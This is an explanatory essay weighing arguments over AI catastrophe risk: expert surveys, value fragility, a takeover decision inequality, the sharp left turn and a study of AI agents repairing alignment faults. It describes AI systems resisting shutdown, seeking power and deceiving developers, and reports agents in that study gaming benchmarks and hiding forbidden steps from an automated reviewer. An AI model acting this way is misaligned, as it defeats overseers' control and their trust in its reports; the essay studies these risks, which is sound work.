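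Some answers may not explain a person's estimate. Point 43 is that too few people have noticed or understood the risks. One respondent disagreed and commented that anyone with a lower probability of doom basically has to disagree. This person's answer followed from their overall estimate, so it can't be the reason for that estimate.

The poll is also four years old. In a retrospective about a year later, the pollster guessed that the overall distribution still held, perhaps with slightly more disagreement, but had not repeated the poll. Progress on AI governance had made the pollster somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. The pollster also hoped someone would run the poll again with separate scores for agreement and risk.

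### Researchers who may never have considered the premises

The DeepMind respondents had all read the argument they were judging, but many machine learning researchers may not have. Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, including about ten safety researchers. About two thirds of the 111 were academics. The respondents rated their familiarity with various technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

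One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, because these are useful for almost any goal. Classical proponents rely on it when they predict that a misaligned system would try to gain power. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

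The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and were more likely to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Among all respondents, 37 percent agreed that future systems will be tools without their own goals, 35 percent that we can always turn them off, and 51 percent that self-preservation drives will emerge.

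People who hold the tool view disagree with the classical argument at an earlier step than Christiano or the DeepMind team do. A system without goals of its own cannot have the wrong ones, so there is no question of whether its alignment will generalize. A typical researcher who gives 5 percent and an alignment specialist who gives 20 percent may therefore both reject premises, but for entirely different reasons. The nine statements do not cover value fragility or the generalization gap. The statement about turning systems off comes closest to covering the premise about the first critical try, since anyone who can always turn a system off can also recover from its failures.

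Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. Some of the results fit this. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts statistically for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). Concern may also lead people to read about alignment, rather than the other way around.

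In a small experiment within the survey, Field had each respondent read a short passage, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. Three passages were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If people were sceptical mainly because they had not encountered the arguments, reading one should have changed more minds. But the reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

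Researchers can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most of them knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. The survey makes it plausible that many researchers have not considered the premises in their classical form, but it doesn't show how many of the 63 percent would accept them after an explanation.

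Grace and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by showing researchers an argument before asking about it. They used a formulation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". According to *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*, they introduced this as an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk, so respondents knew what it was meant to support.

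Of those who answered, 41 percent called the problem very important and another 13 percent put it among the most important in the field. Thirty-six percent considered it harder than other problems in AI, and another 21 percent considered it much harder. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports AI researchers' answers to the same questions in 2016, when 33 percent considered the problem harder or much harder than others and 63 percent thought working on it less valuable or much less valuable. The share who consider it harder than others rose from 33 to 57 percent between the two surveys, although the 2023 survey drew on more conferences.

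The median estimates of the probability of catastrophe in the same survey were only 5 and 10 percent, so many researchers seem to think the alignment problem is important and difficult but unlikely to end in disaster. Because each respondent received only some of the questions, we cannot tell how many held all three opinions, or whether they expect researchers to solve the problem or think an unsolved one would be survivable.

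Grace and colleagues came closer to finding a rejected premise when they asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. More than 80 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent considered only one trait less likely than not, taking actions to attain power, even though a single power-seeking system anywhere in the world would have been enough for a "yes". This suggests that ordinary researchers doubt power-seeking more than unpredictability, which fits the tool view in Field's survey.

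### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Russell accepts much of the classical reasoning. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he and Bostrom defend a version of instrumental convergence. In a 2019 book, Russell argued that anything with a definite objective will act as if it also had instrumental goals, which are means to that objective.

Russell's remark about getting what you ask for is harder to match to one premise. It describes a system that faithfully pursues its stated objective when that objective omits something people want. This resembles value fragility because the danger comes from a flaw in the specified values, but Russell does not claim here that a slight flaw would make the future nearly worthless. It also differs from the generalization gap because the system has the goal it was given. A researcher who called Russell's problem "very important" has therefore accepted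 a weaker claim than value fragility and has not said anything about the generalization gap.

Hinton's warning that humanity will be "toast" unless AI systems care about people is about systems that do not care about people at all. Someone could agree with it but reject value fragility, expecting systems that care imperfectly to treat people well. Neither this warning nor his remark that humanity gets no second chance is about how far alignment generalizes, so his low estimate is not enough to count him as a sceptic about the generalization gap.

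Even a detailed calculation, such as Bengio's 2023 estimate, can leave it unclear which premises a scientist accepts. His probability that AI is turned against humanity could depend on value fragility, the generalization gap and the first critical try, but it could also depend on ordinary misuse. He departs most clearly from the classical argument by giving humanity an even chance of holding off such attacks, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think people would have almost no chance against a superintelligence.

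In the table, "not stated" applies only to the remarks or answers named in the first column. The same person may have discussed the premise elsewhere.

| Who | Value fragility | Generalization gap | First critical try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, "toast" and "second chance" remarks | weaker version: AI must care about people | not stated | accepts that failure is irreversible |
| Bengio, 2023 calculation | not stated | not stated | not stated; gives people an even chance of holding off an attack |
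| Russell, alignment problem and instrumental convergence | weaker version: a flawed objective is dangerous | not stated | not stated |
| Christiano, 2022 remarks on retries and gradual training | not stated | doubts that alignment must survive a drastic leap | accepts irreversibility, rejects the claim that nothing can be learned beforehand |
| Turner, interview with McLean | rejects a related claim, that AI takes requests too literally | not stated | not stated |
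| DeepMind respondents, 2022 | no direct question | divided | mostly agree, some call it misleading |
| Field's respondents | no question | no question | 35% think we can always turn AI off |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 alignment question | 54% call Russell's related problem very important or more | no question | no question |

No one in the table rejects value fragility outright. Turner comes closest, but he was discussing whether AI systems misunderstand what people want, not how much would be lost if they got it slightly wrong. So anyone who says the scientists give low estimates because they reject value fragility is inferring that rejection from the estimates themselves.

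## What rejecting value fragility does to the probability

If a scientist did reject value fragility, the effect on their probability of catastrophe would depend on where the argument uses the premise.

Yudkowsky set out the premise in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he expects something dull if the inheritance fails.

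Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery, but not actual discovery, spends eternity feeling that it has learned something. A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

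Human values are complex if describing them takes a great deal of information, and fragile if a small error in the description ruins the result. Something can have one property without the other. A four-digit PIN is simple, but one wrong digit makes it useless. Readers can enjoy a long, complex novel despite a few misprints. Yudkowsky thinks human values are both complex and fragile. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, though not that every omission would be. He also says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, so the essay mostly gives his conclusion and some examples.

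### How wrong is slightly wrong?

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, is not convinced that value fragility makes alignment hard enough for catastrophe to be likely. In the usual examples, a person writes out human values by hand and leaves one out entirely. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. A machine learning system that has seen many faces makes subtler mistakes, and she expects the errors in learned values to be similarly mild.

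Grace also thinks the examples assume that one AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually while people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence. Companies and political processes already have imperfect aims, and law and social pressure restrain them. She suggests that even if slightly wrong values became permanent, we might still recognise the result as a utopia, though not the best one.

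Other alignment researchers reply that "slightly wrong" has no clear meaning until someone says how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Values that seem close to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation.

Some simple mathematics shows how much depends on the measure. Let U be the score that human values give to a possible future, from 0 to 100, and let U′ be the score the AI gives it. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than ε for any future. The AI chooses c, the future it scores highest, while b is the best future by human standards. Then

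U(c) ≥ U′(c) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

If ε is 5 points, the AI's choice is at most 10 points worse than the best possible future, so value is not fragile under this measure. Distance can also be measured by the share of futures that the AI scores wrongly. If the AI scores all but one in a million correctly, its values are extremely close to human values by this measure, but it will still choose a worthless future if it gives that single future 101 points.

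Yudkowsky's mind without boredom resembles the second case. It would agree with people about nearly everything in ordinary life but disagree enormously about a billion years of repetition, which only a very powerful agent could arrange. Grace's comparison with faces supports her only if learning keeps errors small in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

Image recognition gives mixed evidence on this. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they often get noise that no person would recognise. But Carlsmith, the philosopher whose six-premise version of the argument appears later, notes that current systems give quite reasonable answers when asked for the most cat-like image possible. He thinks it is unclear which test is better.

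Whether value is fragile matters most if an AI system searches hard for the future it ranks highest. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts her outline of that case with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Someone who doubts this claim can accept that value is fragile and still doubt that any AI system will destroy it.

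### Before and after a takeover

Value fragility bears most directly on what an AI does after it has taken over. It implies that if an AI with slightly wrong values reshaped the world to suit them, people would find the result almost worthless. This is the subject of Yudkowsky's original essay.

Whether the AI would try to take over in the first place is a separate question. Carlsmith analyses it by asking how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it wants the power, how averse it is to the means, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. A simplified version of this comparison is that the AI makes the attempt if

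p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > B

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is how much it values success, and F is how much it values the result of a failed attempt. I is its aversion to the means, and B is the value of the best future it can expect without taking over. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the AI has no aversion to the means, the condition becomes p > B.

Suppose takeover is easy, with p at 0.999. The AI attempts takeover whether it values the future under human control at 0.05 or 0.99. It needs only a small gain, so it hardly matters whether slightly different values lead to very different futures. Having many possible methods also helps the AI find one it has little aversion to.

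The same reasoning applies even to an AI with perfect values, and Carlsmith thinks the classical case for expecting it to take over is about as strong. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a "sovereign". It wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and can safely ignore any human who tries to stop it. A sovereign would still take control of the world, though people would like what it did afterwards. An AI might refrain if it objected to the takeover itself, for instance because it cared about fairness or about people governing themselves.

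Now suppose takeover is hard, with p at 0.3. The AI attempts it only if B is below 0.3, which can depend on whether value is fragile. If it is, people would find the AI's ideal future worthless, and the AI may find theirs worthless too, so it would have little to lose by attempting takeover. If value is not fragile, B might be 0.9, and the AI would do better to cooperate.

B could also be high for other reasons. People might credibly promise AI systems a share of what they want, or might never reshape the world thoroughly enough for small differences in values to matter. An AI that cares mostly about its current task may not mind what people do in a thousand years. S could also be lower than it seems, because if a takeover needed many AI systems with different goals, each would get only part of the gains.

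Someone who expects takeover to be easy can reject value fragility and keep most of their probability of catastrophe, because a permanent loss of human control is a catastrophe even if everyone survives it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare the contest to cavalry against a modern army, could do this. Value fragility matters more to someone who is estimating the chance of extinction or of a worthless future and expects the AI's values to be nearly right.

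### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on AI values that nearly match human ones than on values that are alien from the start. They expect training to produce a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores, and they expect the future that would best satisfy those drives to be worthless to people. In the fifth chapter they argue that if an AI has a huge mix of preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended". The AI could then always satisfy that preference slightly better by using a little more matter and energy.

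Carlsmith criticised this argument in a 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He treats the argument as a special case of an older concern that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. He accepts that value fragility applies to AI systems that pursue long-term outcomes with extreme intensity, and that current techniques would not give such systems the right values. But he denies that developers need to build systems like that.

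Carlsmith would rather build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a system needs motives that rule out certain actions, which in the inequality above means a large I. He thinks these motives can tolerate more error than goals about the long-term future. In one of his examples, an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI might still refuse to lie whenever lying would help it gain power. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise nearly all cats without having quite the human concept of a cat, though finding the most cat-like image possible would test its concept much more severely.

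He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares infer too much from a single open-ended preference. Such a preference gives an AI some reason to want more power, but its other motives may outweigh that reason unless taking over would require almost no sacrifice. He thinks they mostly assume this. He doubts that it holds for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help researchers make later systems safe.

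Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and Soares agree that building systems which accept correction is the better near-term aim, but expect this to fail as well. He is optimistic about today's well-behaved models, and expects them to reply that good behaviour in the situations seen so far is little evidence of good behaviour in the situations that matter most. This part of the dispute is about how far alignment generalizes, which is a separate premise from value fragility.

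Carlsmith himself lists several difficulties that support the pessimists' case. An AI that will not lie may find a way to take over without lying. If its aversion to seizing power is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it, but too strong an aversion may make the system too cautious to be useful. Strange motives also make all of this harder to predict. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down chances to take control.

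Someone who finds Carlsmith persuasive would lower their probability of catastrophe while still believing that value is fragile.

### Does mild misalignment lead to power-seeking?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that small errors in alignment would not be enough to make an AI disempower humanity. For example, an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nothing about it suggests that it would overthrow anyone to promote tea drinking.

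Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one therefore has to show that AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks this would take a much more serious fault than the one in the tea example. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting", or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

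He also disputes an argument based on counting possible goals. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that can shut down or keep their options open. In one of their examples, an agent can enter either a room with several possible states or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Of all the ways to shuffle the values the agent gives to these states, at least as many make it prefer the room as make it prefer shutdown.

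Thorstad replies that training does not shuffle an agent's values. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. A version of him with those values swapped is mathematically possible, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would not make him any more likely to harm her. MIRI claims that most possible goals would be very bad for humanity. Thorstad's reply is a strong objection to predicting an AI's goals from that claim alone, because we would also need to know which goals training tends to produce.

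His evidence from language models is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it knew what people would want, but a system can know this without being motivated by it, and GPT-4o had nothing to gain from a different answer.

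The best answer to Thorstad is that a small error can become a large one when the AI has enough resources. Suppose the tea-loving AI considers disempowering humanity as bad as losing 10²⁰ cups of tea. Eight billion people drinking ten cups a day would need about 3.4 million years to drink that many, so on Earth the AI's fondness for tea would be harmless for a very long time. If the AI could put eight billion tea drinkers on each of a thousand planets, they would drink that many in about 3,400 years. An AI that cared equally about all future tea would then have a reason to take control, even though nobody would have noticed anything wrong with it earlier.

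This answer depends on the AI wanting more tea without limit, far into the future. It fails if the AI is satisfied after a certain amount, if its concern for people grows just as fast, or if it refuses to disempower people however much tea it would gain. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about open-ended preferences, if true, would support part of this answer. But Carlsmith thinks they give no strong argument that an AI will have so many different drives that at least one is bound to be open-ended.

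Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish that AI systems will seek power in a catastrophic way. Someone who agrees with him has good reason to give up an estimate of 95 percent, but he does not offer another estimate to replace it.

### An illustration with numbers

The following calculation uses invented probabilities. Suppose that people have built a superintelligence with somewhat wrong goals. If takeover is easy, the chance that it takes over is 95 percent whether or not value is fragile. If takeover is hard, it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding once it tries. The chance that it tries is 80 percent if value is fragile and 20 percent if not. Then, writing E for the probability that takeover is easy,

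P(takeover) = E × 0.95 + (1 − E) × P(tries, given that takeover is hard) × 0.5

| Probability that takeover is easy | Takeover if value is fragile | Takeover if value is not fragile | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 86.5% | by a factor of 1.3 |
| 10% | 45.5% | 18.5% | by a factor of 3.7 |

Rejecting value fragility completely lowers the probability of catastrophe by only three percentage points for a person who is 90 percent sure that takeover is easy, and by 27 points for a person who is 90 percent sure that it is hard. Even the 27-point drop covers less than two of the 6.75 doublings of the odds that separate 15 percent from 95 percent.

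These figures are for losing control. To get the probability of the narrower event, a takeover that leads to a worthless future, we also need the chance that the AI's values are nearly right. Suppose this chance is 90 percent, and that wildly wrong values always ruin the future, while nearly right values ruin it 95 percent of the time if value is fragile and 20 percent of the time if not. The chance that a takeover leads to a worthless future is then 95.5 percent if value is fragile and 28 percent if not. For the person who thinks takeover is probably easy, rejecting value fragility now reduces the total from about 85 percent to 24 percent.

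## Whether alignment generalizes as far as capabilities

Carlsmith's hope for AI systems that refuse to seize power depends on whether they keep refusing as they become more capable. Classical proponents expect that they won't. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares described the tendency of capabilities to generalize further than alignment as one of the field's most central technical difficulties, and one that every workable plan will probably have to address.

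### Why skills carry over and goals may not

In his list of 43 reasons, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't let a system try to overthrow them and then adjust its weights to discourage the attempt, because a successful attempt would leave nobody to make the adjustment. He concludes that they have to train alignment in safe situations and then rely on it in dangerous ones. Skills have to carry over in the same way, since nobody can let a system fail a million times at a huge task in the real world. Yudkowsky expects that skills will carry over and alignment won't.

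His reason is the one behind premise 4, that contact with the world corrects mistaken beliefs. A system that is wrong about how a metal bends will make predictions that fail, and training will adjust the weights that produced them. If the system keeps learning after training, it also has a reason to correct the belief itself, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. Many training tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking. Soares compares these habits to an attractor, which is like the bottom of a bowl where a marble ends up wherever on the rim it starts.

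The attractor doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose developers want a tutoring system to help pupils understand mathematics, and they score it on the pupils' exam results. Call understanding goal A and exam results goal B. While explaining the subject is the only way to improve the results, both goals recommend the same actions, so

training score of a system pursuing A = training score of a system pursuing B

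and the score gives no reason to prefer A. If the system later becomes able to steal the exam paper, the two goals recommend different actions. A system pursuing B will steal the paper, and none of its predictions will have failed. Only the developers would call this an error, and they can correct it only if they notice it and still control the system.

Training may even favour the wrong goal. Yudkowsky points out that people who rate a system's answers make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns to please the raters can score higher than one that learns what they intended.

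Greater ability can also undo good behaviour that training produced. A system that reasons well will find reasons to resist shutdown, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal it might have (instrumental convergence). Yudkowsky compares training it to accept shutdown with teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 is 555. The exception may hold on the training problems but fail on new ones, because everything else the system knows about arithmetic implies 444.

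Soares illustrates the process with a fictional company called OpenMind. It trains AI systems in games and simulations to pursue objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering. It still avoids persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, because that is part of thinking accurately. But it no longer accepts removal, and it deceives the staff when that is useful.

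The sharp left turn is a scenario in which an AI system's capabilities generalize further than its alignment. Soares has in mind a system gaining intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. The system need not redesign itself for this to happen.

### Which parts of the claim the gap needs

The sharp left turn combines several claims, and a person can accept some without the others:

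- Far generalization: an AI system performs well in many areas for which nobody trained it.
- Simultaneity: its abilities in these areas improve together.
- Suddenness: the improvement comes in a jump.
- Failure of alignment: methods that kept earlier systems aligned stop working.
- Failed intervention: people don't notice in time, or they notice but can't fix the problem.

The generalization gap requires only that capabilities generalize far and alignment fails to, so it could open gradually over several years. Christiano and one of the DeepMind respondents doubt that capabilities will leap drastically, but this doesn't commit them to thinking that alignment generalizes well. Suddenness matters more to whether people can intervene, which the premises about the first critical try and society's response cover.

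A jump in capabilities is most plausible if one missing skill holds back many others. For example, an AI system that learned to keep good notes could accumulate knowledge for months without any change to its weights. Safety methods that adjust the weights would not affect what it learned this way.

An AI system with good goals might help preserve them, because a system that cares about people's welfare has a reason to avoid any change that would make it stop caring. This helps only if the system starts with the right goal. The tutoring system that cares about exam results could still steal the exam paper, even if it protected that goal perfectly.

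### The comparison with human evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky support their claim with the one known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully an individual passes on its genes, including through relatives. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and in their environment these drives served fitness well. Humans later became able to understand genetic fitness and pursue it deliberately, but they invented condoms instead.

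Soares takes two lessons from this. The first is that human abilities carried over to tasks that selection had never tested, such as landing on the Moon, while the apparent match between human motives and genetic fitness broke down. The second is that human abilities grew abruptly compared with those of other species. Plots of the greatest speed, altitude and cargo that animals had achieved would bend sharply upwards with humans and their machines.

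The best-developed reply comes from Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans developed culture, which let them pass on part of what they had learned. Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second, that a generation lasts 20 years and that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them:

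2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

1.2 billion / 10,000 ≈ 120,000 updates passed on

If one generation of natural selection counts as a single update, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The brain had long been able to learn, and culture suddenly increased the effect of that ability.

According to Pope, AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They use most of their computing power to train one large model. To imitate evolution, they would have to train an enormous number of models, deleting each one and slightly changing the design of the next. He accepts that progress could still become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but he thinks people could study both on current systems first.

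Pope also denies that condoms and ice cream show a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Each person's brain learns from its own surroundings, so prehistoric and modern humans are more like two systems with the same design and different training data than one system moved to a new environment. He thinks AI training is better compared to the way a single person acquires values while growing up.

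Pope concludes that evolution is no guide to how AI will develop, even as an illustration. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this quite a leap. Almost every argument from past cases involves some mechanism that doesn't apply exactly to the new case, so Pope's standard would rule out most such arguments.

Pope's history is also open to doubt. Many animals teach their young or leave them a changed environment, as beavers do with their dams, so humans were not the first to pass on more than genes. A reader of his essay pointed out that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups, which the beginning of culture doesn't explain.

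The objection about training data weakens the analogy more, because it removes the clearest supposed example of goals failing to generalize. But it doesn't affect the tutoring example, because two goals can produce the same training score and later lead to different behavior, whether or not this happened to our ancestors.

### A designer in place of natural selection

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. Ev created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, which worked well when she tested them in Africa. In 2025 she comes back to find people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. This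 surprises Ev even though she chose the drives deliberately and tested the result, as AI developers do.

Humans produced the new conditions that surprised Ev, and Byrnes attributes this to a loop in which they think of ideas, select the ones that work or make sense, and build further ideas on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero could run such a loop in chess, where the rules determine the result of every game. Proof-checking software lets AI systems run it in mathematics. Humans can run it in any field, because they can often tell without an outside check whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes thinks Pope explains how humans pass on ideas but neglects how they select and build on them.

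An AI system that ran the full loop in every field would keep discovering options its developers had never considered. It could use experiments and logical consistency to check whether its ideas were true, but it would have no similar way to check whether outcomes were good. Its abilities would therefore keep up with the changes it caused, but its alignment might not. Byrnes judged that the public models of early 2025 could not run the full loop to any significant degree, though he warned that unreleased ones might already be starting to.

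Katja Grace and others have a good reply to the story of Ev. They think she should be fairly pleased, since humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that whether she would be pleased depends on what she really wanted. For example, she might or might not mind if people replaced DNA with another molecule. He claims only that developers may be as surprised as Ev, and that the surprise could be unpleasant.

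The other reply is that Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and correct them. Byrnes considers this difference important and agrees that people currently take part in nearly every step when they use AI models. He doubts that people will stay this involved once systems can run the loop without them.

### Understanding what people want

Some researchers hold that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, a view Byrnes attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. They argue that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one. On this view, an AI system that learns people's preferences will have guidance even about actions that nobody can yet perform, and it can ask or act cautiously when those preferences don't settle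 what to do.

A commenter on Byrnes's post added that Ev gave humans only a few crude drives, while developers give their models far more detail about human values, drawn from court judgments, works of philosophy and millions of personal stories.

Both points are good reasons to expect AI systems to know what people want, but weaker reasons to expect them to act on it. Thorstad's test of GPT-4o had the same problem. Soares wrote in 2022 that it would not reassure him if language models answered moral questions as well as they answer other questions. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he doesn't think a cleverer chimpanzee would therefore be more willing than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness.

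If Soares is right, good behaviour in today's models tells us little, because his theory also predicts it. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of the gap, which is odds of 9 to 1. They think today's models would behave well with probability 0.95 if there were no gap and 0.9 if there were one. When the models do behave well, the odds become

9 × 0.9 / 0.95 ≈ 8.5 to 1

or 89.5 percent. A second person starts with the same odds but expects a gap to show itself early, so they put the probability of good behaviour at only 0.3 if there is a gap. Their odds fall to about 2.8 to 1, or 74 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people could watch the same models behave well and draw different conclusions.

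Soares anticipated the complaint that this makes his view impossible to refute. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might also change it, though he could not specify the thresholds in advance. He admitted that people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late, because he thinks most of the early warning evidence has already arrived.

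### Repairing ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI systems can find ways to repair faults in other models' alignment. The ten faults, all of which researchers already know how to measure, included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). The models to be repaired were small, with at most about seven billion weights.

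For each fault, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper about it, train the model for roughly half an hour on one chip and submit the result for scoring. The agents could not use a stronger model to generate training examples. A separate program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

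The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests, for each fault. On each benchmark, the measure of success was the share of the original shortfall that the method removed:

share removed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined the shares using the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product, so a method had to work on several versions of the same fault to score well. A method that removed 90 percent of the shortfall on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

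The repairs generalized in three ways. For all ten faults, the model repaired with the agents' top method did better than the unrepaired model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those methods also reduced almost every fault when models were tested with Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns.

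In other runs lasting a week, agents reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. Claude Sonnet 5 also designed training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on the ten faults, though Chen and colleagues warn that these scores don't directly measure its overall alignment.

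The agents' scores on the benchmarks they were optimising are probably too high, because the best method for each fault was chosen as the highest scorer of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores contained independent, normally distributed errors, the top one would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. The results on the unseen benchmark avoid this problem, since Chen and colleagues did not use it to pick the best method.

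Another finding favours the pessimists. When the agents optimised a model against a single benchmark, its behaviour improved on that benchmark but not elsewhere, which is a small instance of what Soares describes. Using several different benchmarks solved the problem in this case.

The agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their runs and excluded 2.4 percent, or about 38, for breaking the rules. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some built training data to imitate the benchmark. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, from the automated reviewer. Anthropic presumably did not intend Claude Opus 4.8 to deceive reviewers, but the model sometimes did when the task rewarded high scores. The rate was low, but it includes only detected cheating.

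The study does not test the most important case, because none of the repaired models could have taken over the world. Yudkowsky expects some dangerous behaviour to appear only once a system believes it could defeat its developers. A system waiting for that moment would have good reason to pass the benchmarks and the audit. Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure, and they distinguish these from problems where people cannot reliably judge the answers.

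Their test on larger models also shows only that the method transfers from one model to another, because they trained each larger model again with the same method. This supports Pope, who listed eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 combinations. The test doesn't show that a single model keeps its good behaviour as it becomes more capable. To test that, researchers could align a model, increase its abilities by other means and then measure its alignment again. Pope proposed a similar experiment, in which researchers pick one item from each of his lists and check whether the advance makes the alignment technique less effective.

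If alignment failed in such an experiment, that would not prove the pessimists right either. A small model might misbehave because it misunderstood an instruction, and a system able to take over would be much less likely to make that mistake.

### No gap, or a gap that work can close

There are two reasons someone might doubt that the generalization gap will cause a catastrophe. They may reject premise 4 because they think alignment generalizes about as well as capabilities do, so there is no gap. Or they may accept the premise and think the gap exists by default, but be optimistic about tractability because they think researchers can close it.

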